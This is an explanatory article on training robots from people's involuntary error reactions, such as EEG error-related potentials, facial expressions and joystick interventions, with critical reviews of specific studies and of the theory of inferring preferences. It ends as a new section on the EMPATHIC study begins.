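# Learning from human surprise and error detection

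## What a reaction to a mistake can teach a machine

Learning from human surprise and error detection is a family of methods for training robots and other learning agents on people's reactions to a machine's mistakes. It is part of the wider study of learning from human feedback, in which people supply judgements that programmers find hard to write as a formula. People usually give this feedback deliberately, by rating what the machine did or showing it what to do. Error-based methods instead use reactions that would mostly occur anyway, in people's brain activity, facial expressions or use of the controls.

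Suppose a woman is watching a robot arm clear her kitchen table. As the arm reaches for a plate, its elbow swings too low and knocks over a cup of coffee. Within a fraction of a second, her brain's electrical activity changes. She flinches, then grabs the joystick, stops the arm and steers it clear of the spill.

Any of these reactions can serve as an error signal, a measurable human reaction that a learning system uses as evidence that the agent has just done something wrong. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, can detect the brain response, called the error-related potential (ErrP), and a camera can detect the flinch. Grabbing the joystick is an intervention, which needs no extra sensor because the machine registers the change of control directly. Her steering afterwards is a correction. The intervention shows only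 that something had gone wrong by that moment, while the correction also gives some information about what she would have preferred.

All this differs from a demonstration, in which she would take the joystick at the start and clear the table herself while the machine recorded her, and from a comparison, in which she would watch two runs and say which was better. Both require her to set aside time to teach. A system that asks for comparisons also chooses which behaviour she judges, whereas a flinch is an unprompted reaction to whatever the machine is doing.

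When people react without meaning to teach the machine, the information in their reactions is usually called implicit feedback. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) traces the term to information retrieval, where people open search results for their own purposes, perhaps unaware that the search engine learns from this. By this test, the grab at the joystick is also implicit, at least if the person wanted only to save the crockery. Usage varies, though. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, treat intention and form of expression as separate dimensions, so a spoken complaint to a household robot is implicit in form even if the speaker means to instruct it.

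A system can use a button press as feedback almost directly, but to use a grimace it needs a statistical model that turns pixels into a judgement, and somebody has to train that model first. Learning from implicit feedback such as a grimace therefore involves two learning problems, and mistakes in interpreting the reaction carry over into what the system learns from it.

### Reward, policy and value

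Most of these systems use reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from a score. At each step, the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Training looks for a policy that maximizes the total reward over time. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines this total as the expected value of the sum of γ^t · r_t over all steps t, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead adds about 0.35.

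A value function estimates the total future reward from a situation, or from an action taken in it. AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go, used a value network to predict the winner and a policy network to select the next move, according to Google DeepMind.

The difference between reward and value matters when interpreting a flinch. While someone's elbow swings towards a cup, nothing has broken and the reward is still zero, but the value of the situation has already dropped. A person who tenses up then is responding to something like value, while a person who winces at the crash is responding to something more like reward. Cui and colleagues note that people react after a variable delay and sometimes in anticipation, so a learning system has to work out which moment a reaction belongs to before using it.

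Human reactions are useful partly because good reward functions are hard to write. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, gives the example of a robot arm moving among household objects. People tend to prefer a path that leaves some clearance, even when it is longer, but a reward based only on speed and success doesn't capture that preference. A programmer could add a term for clearance, but would then have to decide how much clearance to require, around which objects, and how much extra time to allow. Human reactions can also help with credit assignment, because they typically come soon after the movement that caused them. If a robot clearing a table receives a score only when it finishes, it has to work out which of several hundred movements earned that score.

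### Surprise has no sign

The woman in the kitchen felt surprise, among other things. The standard measure of surprise, from information theory, is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the person gave the event, regardless of its true frequency. An event she gave a one-in-eight chance carries 3 bits of surprise, a coin toss carries 1, and something she was certain of carries none.

This is only one possible definition of surprise. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) collects 18 and finds no consensus on which should be called surprise. Some measure how far an observation shifts a person's beliefs, and others measure how strongly it suggests that the world has changed.

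Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2016) raise a decent objection to the logarithm in *Balancing New Against Old Information*. They point out that parking next to a green BMW with a 5 in its number plate is very unlikely but surprises nobody, because nobody expected a different car. They argue that surprise depends on how firmly a person holds a belief. In one of their examples, two colleagues each give one of four candidates a 25% chance of becoming chief executive. One colleague expects somebody else to win, and the other has no opinion about any of the four. When the candidate wins, the logarithm assigns 2 bits of surprise to each colleague, but their proposed measure assigns more to the one with the firm opinion. If they are right, somebody who has never seen a robot arm at work should react less to its failures than somebody who knows how it normally moves, and a training signal based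 on those reactions would depend on who is watching.

Whichever definition one picks, surprise does not distinguish good from bad. The usual illustration is AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Google DeepMind (2026) recalls that professional commentators first took it for a mistake and that it proved decisive. Envisioning's *Move 37* gives the program's own estimate of the move's probability as roughly one in ten thousand, which comes to 13.3 bits. A pointless stone in a corner, if it were equally improbable, would also come to 13.3 bits. (The estimate belongs to the program, and what the spectators would have said is anyone's guess. The move's reputation may be inflated as well: *What was so great about move 37* reports that stronger Go engines now rate it very good but not optimal.)

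The commentators' reaction shows that surprise, noticing an error and disapproval don't always occur together. They were surprised, and they also believed they had noticed an error, which, unlike surprise, requires a view of what the right move would have been. Their view was wrong, so an error signal recorded from them would have taught AlphaGo to avoid one of its best-known moves.

Disapproval means that the person minds the error, which is different from noticing it or being surprised by it. She can notice an error without minding it, as when the robot puts the forks in the spoon drawer and she laughs. She can also mind an error very much without being surprised. If a robot vacuum jams itself under the same sofa every evening, by the second week its owner puts the chance at 95 percent, and the event carries only 0.07 bits of surprise. A signal that tracked surprise alone would fade just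 as the fault became a habit, which is roughly the opposite of what a designer wants. Training needs a measure of disapproval, but the sensors pick up some mixture of surprise, error detection and disapproval.

### The case for using reactions anyway

The first argument for learning from people's reactions is that it adds no burden. Cui and colleagues observe that people already scowl at robot vacuums and rebuke automatic doors, whether or not anything is learning from them. Kim argues that explicit methods, such as button presses, annotations and comparisons, interrupt the interaction and tire the person out.

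Reacting to a mistake takes little extra effort once a person is there and paying attention. The setup is more demanding, since EEG recording requires the person to wear a cap, and intervention requires someone to watch with a hand near the controls.

The second argument is that spotting a mistake is often easier than showing the right action. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, give the example of a simulated helicopter. Flying it takes an expert, but a lay person can see when it is about to crash. Many robots also have more joints than anyone can control through a simple interface. And a person who knows that the agent did badly may not know why, so they can give a thumbs-down more easily than advice.

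This advantage disappears when the mistake is hard to see. Knox and Stone left open how to handle tasks where the behaviour is hidden or its results come late, which is a problem because a person cannot react to an error whose consequences only appear a week later. Cui and colleagues also expect implicit feedback to convey less information than explicit teaching in the same time, and to be harder to interpret, since a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. They present it as a complement to deliberate teaching, which seems right.

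### What behaviour leaves open

Error signals also matter for a more philosophical reason. A machine that infers what people want from what they do must assume something about how well their actions serve their goals. The common assumption is that people choose well for their own ends, apart from random slips. But people also err in systematic ways, such as forgetting, planning badly and holding false beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what behaviour can reveal about preferences without that assumption.

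We can describe a person by a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and blunders. Her policy π, what she would do in every possible situation, is then p(R). An observer who knows π perfectly still cannot recover R, because any reward function fits π when paired with a planner that ignores its input and always outputs π.

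A less silly planner than that one also produces π when paired with the exact opposite of the true reward. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π. In the kitchen example, a woman who wants her cups intact and protects them competently behaves exactly like a woman who wants them smashed and does the wrong thing every time.

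Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simpler explanation does not help, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that writes the explanation down. Going from (p, R) to (−p, −R) takes two changes of sign, which add almost nothing to the program. Some absurd explanations are also among the simplest. In one, she wants nothing and merely executes π. In another, she wants exactly what she is doing at every moment, so she never makes a mistake. They also argue that the sensible explanation people would endorse is more complicated than these, because it has to spell out human biases in detail. This last claim is a conjecture, but the conclusion about opposite goals does not depend on it. The proved results assume a reasonable programming language.

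In their poker example, Alice holds a strong hand, Bob is betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. These goals are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

A person's recognition of her own errors might help separate her goals from her mistakes, but only with an added assumption. If Alice wins at cards and her face falls, this is evidence that she had hoped to lose only if we assume that faces fall at unwanted outcomes. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a premise a normative assumption. No amount of observation can establish it, because her expression is formally just more behaviour covered by the policy π. A planner could make her face fall at outcomes she wanted,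 just as it could make her bet against her own goals.

Armstrong worked through one candidate in a blog post, *Normative assumptions: regret*. Someone receives either a sword or an iPhone, and says "I'm happy" after the sword and "I'm unhappy" after the phone. Let α be how much more he wants the sword than the phone, β how much he likes saying he is happy in general, and γ and δ how much more he likes saying it after the sword and after the phone, respectively. If he is fully rational, his words imply that β + γ is at least zero and β + δ is at most zero. Neither condition includes α, so he may just enjoy making certain sounds after certain gifts. If we also assume that expressions of regret are true, α must be at least zero, which means he wants the sword at least as much as the phone.

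Even then, he might have wanted the sword, tried to lie about it and failed. To make progress on this, the post lets him act beforehand to raise or lower his chance of getting the sword. If he repeatedly works to get it and then says he is pleased, the simplest remaining explanation is that he is competent, so simplicity becomes useful once the assumption is in place.

Armstrong is lukewarm about the assumption. A person thanking a formal relative for a present may express no regret, and a machine that took every expression at face value might learn to minimise regret. Armstrong suggests looking for the brain and body correlates of genuine regret, which is close to what the builders of error-signal systems do for practical reasons. A brain response is harder to fake out of politeness, but inferring what the person wants from it still requires a premise, and the Go commentators show one way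 that premise can fail.

A follow-up post, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, separates regret about an outcome from regret about one's own decision ("Why didn't I stop to think?"). Only regret about a decision gives grounds for modelling a person as partly irrational. Reactions to a robot do not fit neatly into either case, because the woman in the kitchen is judging somebody else's action. That probably makes her reaction easier to use, since her own clumsiness with the joystick does not affect it, but she can still misjudge what the robot was about to do.

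People constantly use behaviour to infer what others want, and they largely agree. In *Is my result wrong*, Armstrong explains that humans share similar mental machinery for interpreting one another, so two observers reach much the same reading of a third person, and that reading roughly matches the third person's own. A designer who assumes that a flinch means disapproval relies on this shared machinery, which seems safe for a cup on a kitchen table but less safe far from ordinary life. In *Why we need a theory of human values*, Armstrong warns that regret, stated preferences and actual choices could all conflict in extreme and unprecedented situations.

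### From button presses to faces

The work that led to today's systems began with deliberate signals. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) introduced a framework for training an agent through a person's approval and disapproval, and a fuller 2009 account tested it with lay trainers. The method resembles clicker training for animals. A person watches the agent and presses one key for good and another for bad. From these presses the agent learns a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts how the trainer would judge action a in situation s. After each press, the program adjusts the model to reduce the difference between the prediction and the press, then picks the action with the highest predicted approval.

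TAMER does not add up future approval the way reinforcement learning adds up future reward. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered the long-term effects, so a press labels the action directly and is more like a value than a reward. Two other design choices also arise with implicit signals. The first is how to treat silence, which TAMER ignores because the trainer may have looked away or left. Metz and colleagues note that one can also read silence as agreement, and the choice makes a large difference when most moments pass without a reaction. The second is how to handle delay. In a driving task with a new action about every 150 milliseconds, a trainer cannot respond to single actions, so the program spread the credit for each press evenly over the car's actions between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

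Nine people trained agents to play the falling-blocks game Tetris. After two practice runs, their agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game, when the programs that learned alone had cleared five at best. Given thousands of games, the best of those programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, while most trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent's play any further. Nineteen people trained agents on the driving task, and those agents had a similar but smaller early advantage. Human judgement helped agents learn quickly at first but did not bring them to a high level of performance, at least with the simple linear model that Knox and Stone used.

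TAMER's trainers knew they were teaching an agent when they pressed keys to give feedback. Over the following decade, researchers replaced the keys with facial expressions and other bodily reactions. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) lists robots that learned from a teacher's smiles, frowns, laughter and signs of discomfort. In several of the face-based studies, as Cui and colleagues point out, participants were told to teach with their expressions, so the expressions were deliberate signals, much like key presses. In their own EMPATHIC study, Cui and colleagues told participants only that their reactions were being recorded. Kim's thesis uses decoded brain responses as part of the reward for a simulated arm, and *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) uses functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which tracks brain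 activity through changes in blood oxygen.

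## Brain responses to a robot's errors as reward

In an error-related potential (ErrP), the voltage over the front and middle of the scalp dips and then rises within about half a second. *Errare machinale est*, a 2014 review by Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, dates the first reports to the early 1990s, when psychologists had people choose quickly between responses. A negative peak appeared 50 to 100 milliseconds after a wrong response, followed by a slower positive wave further back on the head. The size of the negative peak varies with how much the error matters in the task. The later wave seems to depend on whether the person is aware of the error.

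The error-related potential (ErrP) comes later when people learn of an error from an outside source. According to *Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters*, the negative peak comes about 80 milliseconds after a person presses the wrong button, but about 250 milliseconds after a display tells them they chose wrongly. Watching another person make a mistake produces much the same response as the display. The signal probably comes from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in emotion and attention. Robot researchers distinguish observation ErrPs, which occur when a person only watches the robot make a mistake, from interaction ErrPs, which occur when the robot misreads the person's command.

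### From scalp voltage to a verdict

These peaks show up clearly only in averages. An electrode on the scalp also picks up blinks, muscle activity and other brain activity, and a single error response is small compared with this noise. Psychologists reduce the noise by averaging many trials. If the noise is unrelated to the event, averaging 100 trials cuts it to a tenth. A robot that has just turned left has only one trial to go on, so it needs single-trial detection, which means deciding from one short stretch of EEG whether one action looked wrong.

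Akinola, Wang and colleagues (2019) used a fairly typical procedure in *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals*. They recorded brain signals from 64 electrodes while a person watched a simulated robot drive around obstacles, taking one action every 1.5 seconds. They filtered out very slow and very fast changes in the signals, kept 128 samples a second, and extracted the 0.8-second window after each action. Each window holds about 6,500 numbers. A small neural network, the classifier, then learned to use these numbers to label each window as error or no error.

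The classifier needs correct labels to learn from. In a calibration session of about 600 actions, Akinola and colleagues took the labels from a path-planning algorithm. Whenever the robot's move differed from the planner's best move, they labelled the person's brain activity as a response to an error. This assumes that the person was watching, knew the best move and agreed with it. It also requires a task with a known solution, although the method is meant to teach what programmers cannot write down. One option is to calibrate the classifier on an easy task and then use it on the hard one, though it may not work there.

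Accuracy can be misleading for such detectors when errors are rare. If a robot errs in one trial out of nine, a detector that never reports an error is right 89% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of errors it catches and the share of non-errors it correctly identifies, is 50%.

### Error or rarity?

In most of these experiments, researchers program the robot to make infrequent mistakes. Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, reviewed 13 studies and found that in most of them the robot made errors in 20 to 35% of trials. A detector that identifies these errors may be responding to how rare they are.

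The P300 is a positive peak in brain activity about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus that is unexpected, rare or particularly informative (*Online Detection of P300 and Error Potentials in a BCI Speller*). It overlaps in time with the positive wave of the ErrP. *Error Awareness and Salience Processing in the Oddball Task* presents the view that the two reflect similar processes, since both follow events important enough to make people change their behavior. If so, part of the ErrP is a surprise signal, which does not show whether the event was better or worse than expected.

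*The Effect of Static and Dynamic Visual Stimulations on Error Detection* provides some evidence against the simplest version of this worry. In that experiment, 60% of trials were correct, yet correct trials produced the larger P300-type peak. If rarity alone determined the size of the peak, errors would have produced the larger one. But errors were only somewhat rarer than correct trials (1.3 bits of surprise versus 0.7), so the experiment is weak evidence about protocols in which errors are rare.

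A robot's errors may be easier to detect from brain responses when they are rare. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (2017), Kim, Kirchner and colleagues had their robot err in one out of nine calibration trials, so an error carried 3.2 bits of surprise and a correct action 0.2. They then detected errors with a balanced accuracy of about 90%. The robot of Akinola and colleagues moved at random during calibration. It had three possible actions, usually with one best, so roughly two moves in three must have been wrong, which made correct moves more surprising than errors. Detection accuracy ranged from 55 to 75%, depending on the person. The studies differ in so many other ways that this comparison is only weak evidence for an effect of rarity.

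Kim, Kirchner and colleagues expected the response to weaken when a robot errs often, and left the question for later research. A learning robot makes most of its mistakes at the start, so if the response fades when errors are common, the signal will be worst when the robot has most to learn. A cleaner test of whether the detector responds to errors or to surprise would have the robot fail most of the time and check whether the detector starts flagging the rare successes. The distinction matters less in practice for a robot that already gets most things right, because nearly all unexpected events are then errors.

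### Learning what a gesture means

The 2017 study by Kim, Kirchner and colleagues is the clearest case of a robot learning from brain responses alone. A robot arm had to learn whether each of a person's hand gestures meant it should move left, right or forward. An infrared sensor reduced each gesture to four numbers, three for the direction the palm faced and one for how far the hand was open. The robot had no separate program for recognising gestures, so it had to learn to tell them apart and match them to movements at the same time.

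The learning problem was a contextual bandit, a stripped-down form of reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts for a single action. The agent sees a context, here the gesture, picks an action and collects a reward, and its choice has no effect on what comes next. If x stands for the four numbers that describe a gesture, the algorithm estimates the reward of each action a as θ_a · x, a weighted sum whose weights θ_a it learns from experience. It then picks the action with the highest value of

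θ_a · x + c_a(x)

where c_a(x) is a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is large when the robot has seldom tried that action after similar gestures, and it shrinks as evidence accumulates. This makes the robot try movements whose payoff it cannot yet judge, instead of settling on the first one that works.

The reward was 1 if the detector found no ErrP after the movement and 0 if it found one. A reward of 0 adds nothing to an action's total, but the algorithm still counts the attempt, so its estimate for that action falls. A false alarm therefore does little harm, since a correct movement goes unrewarded only once. A missed error is worse because the robot gets a full reward for the wrong movement. To guard against misses, the team ran the detector on two overlapping windows of EEG for each movement and gave the reward only if it found no ErrP in either. In the runs with the real arm, the robot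 made fewer errors for participants whose detectors caught more of them, with a correlation of −0.90 across seven participants.

Each participant first watched 360 pre-programmed trials, including 40 with errors, without making any gestures. The team trained the detector on brain recordings from these trials and kept using it when the participant began to command the robot. Although trained on observation ErrPs, the detector also recognised interaction ErrPs. With a simulated robot, its balanced accuracy averaged 91% across seven people, ranging from 84 to 99%. The robots made significantly fewer errors in the second half of the session than in the first.

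With the real arm, people decided for themselves which gesture to make, and the team checked the robot's choices afterwards on video. Seven people, two of them from the simulation, averaged 90%, with a wider range of 73 to 98%. The team excluded two others, one because of a loose sensor cable and one because the EEG cap slipped. Errors fell here as well, but the team compared the first 45 actions with only 15 later ones and did not test the difference for significance.

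Before each session, the team also trained the algorithm on another person's gestures, three rounds of each type, with simulated perfect feedback, so some of what the robot knew about the gestures came from this training. The team repeated the experiment with one participant and no prior training, and learning was still stable, with a balanced accuracy of 85%. That single run is the best evidence that the robot can learn the whole mapping from brain responses alone.

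The robot also has little to learn, since there are only six ways to pair three gestures one-to-one with three movements. With perfect feedback and reliable gesture recognition, it would make at most two wrong tries per gesture. Achanccaray and colleagues describe a later extension in which people introduced new gestures partway through, and detection accuracy stayed at about 87%. It is less clear whether the approach would work with dozens of possible actions, because the number of wrong tries grows with the number of options and each one takes a few seconds of the person's attention.

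### Speeding up a robot that has its own reward

A less demanding use of brain responses is to help a robot that has a reward function but cannot start learning from it. Akinola and colleagues gave their simulated robot 100 points for reaching a goal and took away 100 for a collision and 1 for every other step. Researchers call such a reward sparse because it gives the robot almost no information until the task is over. The goal was 17 to 19 well-chosen moves away, so a robot moving at random would rarely reach it and find out what earns the 100 points.

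A person in an EEG cap watched the robot for 25 minutes, or about 1,000 actions. The program used the decoded responses to learn a function F̂(s, a), which estimates how likely action a in situation s is to pass without an error response. Meanwhile, the robot kept choosing the action with the highest estimate. This is essentially TAMER with EEG responses in place of key presses. After the session, the robot began ordinary reinforcement learning with the task's own reward. The brain-trained policy controlled 80% of the episodes at first, and its share fell steadily to zero by halfway through training. The human signal guided the robot's exploration without changing the task's reward, so a bad detector could slow learning but not give the robot a wrong goal.

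Akinola and colleagues first tested the method with a simulated observer that was right 55, 60 or 70% of the time. At 60% and above, the robot learned about as well as it did from a carefully designed reward. They then tested the method with seven people. The brain-trained policy guided the robot successfully for the five people whose detectors were right 60 to 67% of the time, but it didn't help for the other two, whose detectors were right 56 and 57% of the time.

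A detector that is wrong four times out of ten can still help, because it gives many verdicts and independent mistakes tend to cancel. If 25 verdicts on the same action are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 85% of the time. If each is right 55% of the time, that falls to about 69%. The boundary between the successful and unsuccessful participants is probably less sharp than the figures suggest. Akinola and colleagues tested each detector for five minutes, or about 200 actions at their usual pace. An accuracy measured on 200 actions has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The task was also narrow, since the goal never moved and the robot always started within the same 20-centimetre square.

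In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) tested error detection with five people and three simple grid games. They measured it by AUC, which is how well a detector ranks errors above non-errors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.77 in a game of moving a cursor to a target, 0.83 in a game of catching a falling egg and 0.89 in a maze.

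They also tested a way to solve the calibration problem. A detector trained only on the egg game, where the right move is obvious, reached an AUC of 0.81 in the maze, while one trained on the cursor game reached 0.69. So a detector can carry over from a task with a known answer to one without, but it loses some performance, and how much it loses depends on the easy task used for training.

The simplest way to use the detector was to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever it found an ErrP. This sped up learning, but it needed a person to watch every step of training, about 2,070 steps on average. Xu and colleagues therefore had people watch 20 recorded games before training began, and learned a reward from their responses. They modelled the observer as someone who would choose action a in situation s with probability

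π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α)

where Q(s, a) is the value the observer places on the action, V(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and α sets how strictly she sticks to the best action. The program searched for the Q that made actions without an ErrP probable and actions with one improbable. Because the model treats good choices as likely and not as certain, a few wrong labels do limited damage.

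A reward can also be calculated from a value function. The value Q(s, a) of action a in situation s equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation, s′, so the reward is Q(s, a) − γ · max Q(s′, a′), where γ is the discount factor. This method suits anticipatory reactions, which are closer to value than to reward. Xu and colleagues smoothed the calculated reward with a further learned term and added it to the game's own reward. They weighted it by 3e^(−n/80), where n is the number of games played, so its weight fell from 3 at the start to about 1.1 after 80 games and 0.15 after 240.

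With this method the agent learned 2.25 times as fast as without human feedback. It needed about 506 human responses on average, 76% fewer than the method that collects a response at every step. At the pace of the EEG sessions, one action every 1.5 seconds, a person would watch for 13 minutes instead of 52.

But averaging cannot correct every kind of mistake. In the maze, the detector was right 77% of the time when the agent made a wrong move, and 72% of the time when it wrongly stayed where it was. The five easiest errors to detect were all wrong moves. If people hardly respond to some kinds of error, collecting more of their responses will not help much, because the detector will keep missing the same ones.

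Xu and colleagues argue that EEG also beats asking people to press a key. They had online workers label an agent's moves in a maze by pressing one key for right and another for wrong. Even after excluding the trials in which people labelled fewer than half the moves, the workers correctly labelled 74% of the right moves and only 53% of the wrong ones at the 1.5-second pace. At half a second per move, the figures were 56 and 22%. The EEG detector got 70% of right moves and 73% of wrong ones. (Those figures come from a table that lists 12 people, although the study describes recruiting five.)

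This comparison is not quite fair, because the key-pressers were anonymous workers at home, while the EEG participants sat in a laboratory with electrodes on their heads. EEG was also no faster at that pace. People pressed the key for a wrong move after 0.54 seconds on average, while the detector needed 0.8 seconds of recording. Comfort is probably the better argument for EEG. Workers rated the slow version 5.4 out of 7 for comfort and the fastest 3.9, and most said they would need at least 1.5 seconds per move to label everything correctly.

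### How close to the wine glass

In the studies so far, an experimenter or a planner could determine which actions were wrong. In *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators*, Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues (2021) tried to learn how close a robot arm can pass to a wine glass before the user gets nervous, which only the user knows. The work was intended for people with severe motor disabilities, who could let the robot steer but might still want a say in how it moves. All 13 participants were able-bodied.

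Eight of them used a joystick to start an arm moving across a table with a wine glass in the middle. If they thought the arm was going to hit the glass, they let go of the joystick, and the arm swerved to avoid it. The error response in these recordings came when participants expected a collision, before anything had gone wrong. The other five participants did a harder task, in which the arm picked up objects and placed them among several obstacles.

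Batzianoulis and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would make the example behaviour a good choice. Some of the example paths were bad, so the team weighted each one by 1 − p, where p is the decoded probability that it provoked an ErrP. The more likely a path was to have provoked an ErrP, the less it counted.

The reward function combined bell-shaped curves of different widths, all centred on the glass. Adding these in different proportions produces a ring of high reward around the glass, and the size of the ring is in effect the clearance the person prefers. The program worked out a path that would score well, adjusted the robot's controller to produce it, then repeated the process with the next few paths.

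After three to five examples, people rarely needed to step in. In the wine-glass task, Batzianoulis and colleagues counted corrections in 60 of 224 trials before learning and 9 of 336 afterwards. In the harder task, corrections fell from 41 of 192 trials to 24 of 320. But the early paths had random settings, and some led straight into the glass, so almost any sensible clearance would have reduced the corrections. There is better evidence that the system learned personal taste. The learned settings differed from person to person, and one participant was content to let the arm pass much closer than another was. The settings were also more similar to those each person had accepted during calibration than to those the person had corrected.

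It is harder to tell how much the EEG contributed, because letting go of the joystick already marks a path as bad, on average 0.76 seconds before the decoder detected the ErrP. People with more accurate decoders had to correct the robot less often during learning, which suggests that the EEG mattered. But the reported fall in corrections does not show whether weights taken from the joystick alone would have done as well. The joystick looks like a better sensor than the EEG for people who can use one.

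The decoder might also have been picking up the hand movement of letting go of the joystick, so the team ran a control experiment in which participants only watched while an operator held the joystick and never released it. The average error response did not differ significantly from the one recorded when participants held the joystick themselves, and the two waveforms correlated at 0.87. This is good evidence that the response came from seeing the dangerous path.

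Without a joystick, however, there is no record of when the person noticed the danger. The decoder was right 83% of the time when it was given the moment of release, and 70% when it had to search the whole movement. For the people the system is meant for, accuracy would be closer to 70%.

### Recordings from people who never saw the robot

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used a much harder task, in which a simulated arm had to pick up a can, carry it past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and a loaf of bread, and set it down at a goal. At each step the arm received the task's sparse reward plus a weighted term from the brain signal, 1 − p, where p is again the decoded probability of an error. Earlier systems had mostly turned the decoder's output into a yes or a no. With the probability itself, a doubtful detection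 changes the reward less than a confident one.

Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with the brain-based reward. It never succeeded with the sparse reward alone, and it succeeded in 54% of attempts with a hand-designed dense reward, which scored the arm throughout on how closely it followed an ideal path. Kim, Shin and Lee call the brain-based result comparable to the dense one. That description is generous, although success varied so much between runs that the size of the gap is uncertain.

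The difficulty is that the EEG came from a public dataset, recorded years earlier from 12 people watching a different robot do something else. The experiment played these recordings to the decoder while the simulated arm was learning, so they cannot contain reactions to what the arm was doing. The brain term can depend on the arm's behaviour only through the rule that decides which recording to play at each moment.

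Kim, Shin and Lee describe feeding the decoder "time-aligned epochs", meaning windows of EEG matched in time, but neither their paper nor Kim's thesis on the same experiment gives the rule for matching them.

The simulator may have classified each movement as good or bad, then played a non-error recording for good movements and an error recording for bad ones. If so, the errors were already labeled by a program, and decoding the EEG only added noise to those labels. With a decoder that is right 80% of the time, this amounts to flipping one label in five, similar to what Akinola and colleagues did with their simulated observer. Such a test has some value because it shows that learning can tolerate the mistakes that real decoders make on real EEG. But the arm could only learn the clearance preferences written into the simulator, so the test cannot show that it learned a person's.

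Alternatively, the recordings may have played in order, whatever the arm was doing. The brain term would then be noise unrelated to the arm's actions. If its average is c, it would add the same amount, c / (1 − γ), to the long-run value of every action, so it would not favor one movement over another. Such noise might still affect exploration, but it seems unlikely to raise success from zero to 39%. The result therefore makes it more likely that the simulator evaluated the arm's actions.

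Kim, Shin and Lee also interpret the arm's paths as a sign of human preference. The paths were less direct than those learned from the dense reward, with an efficiency of 0.59 against 0.74, which the team attributes to aiming for what users want rather than the shortest route. But the arm trained on the sparse reward scored 0.60 without ever completing the task, so indirect paths don't need that explanation. The researchers also measured how close the movement was to "human-aligned" by its distance from an ideal path they had defined in advance.

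Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) used the same 12 people's recordings in a follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, and the matching is just as unclear. They describe the recordings as "streamed sequentially", which taken literally means they were played back in order. That would make the brain term noise. They changed the term to 0.5 − p, so that an undecided decoder adds nothing, and trained for 250,000 steps instead of 150,000. The sparse reward alone reached 22% success. Adding the brain term at a weight of 0.3 raised this to 37%, but at a weight of 0.5 success dropped to 14%. In the earlier experiment, the heaviest weight tested, 0.7, had worked best. The success rates had standard deviations of around 0.4, so some of these differences may be luck, and a run with deliberately shuffled recordings would help.

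### Watching a robot for real

An experiment needs a live observer who reacts to a robot while it learns to show that the robot can learn a preference from brain responses. Achanccaray and colleagues found several such laboratory experiments. In one, a humanoid robot chose one of three objects and the person had to guess which from the robot's gaze. When the person guessed wrong, the resulting ErrP led the robot to change how it used its gaze. Correct guesses rose from chance (33%) to between 70 and 90% within 10 to 40 rounds, with error detection at about 82%. The person was also learning to read the robot during those rounds, so the robot's learning explains only part of the improvement.

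A system may also perform well with very little help from the EEG. In another study in the review, a drilling robot ended up at the correct target 97.3% of the time under human supervision, yet ErrP detection was only about 54% accurate in tests with two people. The supervisor could also redirect the robot with hand gestures, which sensors read from the arm muscles, and those gestures presumably accounted for most of the robot's success. Across the studies in the review, average detection accuracy ranged from that 54% to 87.2%.

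Even a good detector depends on the observer paying attention. Achanccaray and colleagues report that mental arithmetic during a robot task reduced people's error responses, and that participants who grew bored in the second half of a long maze task also responded more weakly. Both findings undermine the idea that this feedback is effortless, since watching a slow robot learn is dull and people will think about other things. *Evaluating robotic actions* suggests using brain responses to train surgical robots because labelling the robot's actions would add to doctors' already heavy workload. If the arithmetic result carries over to the operating theatre, that workload would also weaken the brain responses.

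Near-infrared imaging, used in the 2026 offline study of fNIRS-guided learning, is limited instead by the several seconds that blood oxygen takes to rise after the brain activity that causes it. If a robot acts every 1.5 seconds, a reading taken five seconds after an action also reflects the three actions that followed. The method is therefore better suited to judging a stretch of behaviour than to identifying which movement went wrong.

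## Facial reactions mapped to reward: the EMPATHIC study

Recording a face takes only a camera, which most laptops have, but interpreting the expression is harder. The EEG studies mostly took their training labels from a planner or a script and assumed that the observer agreed with them. In the EMPATHIC study, Cui and colleagues gave observers a financial incentive to agree.

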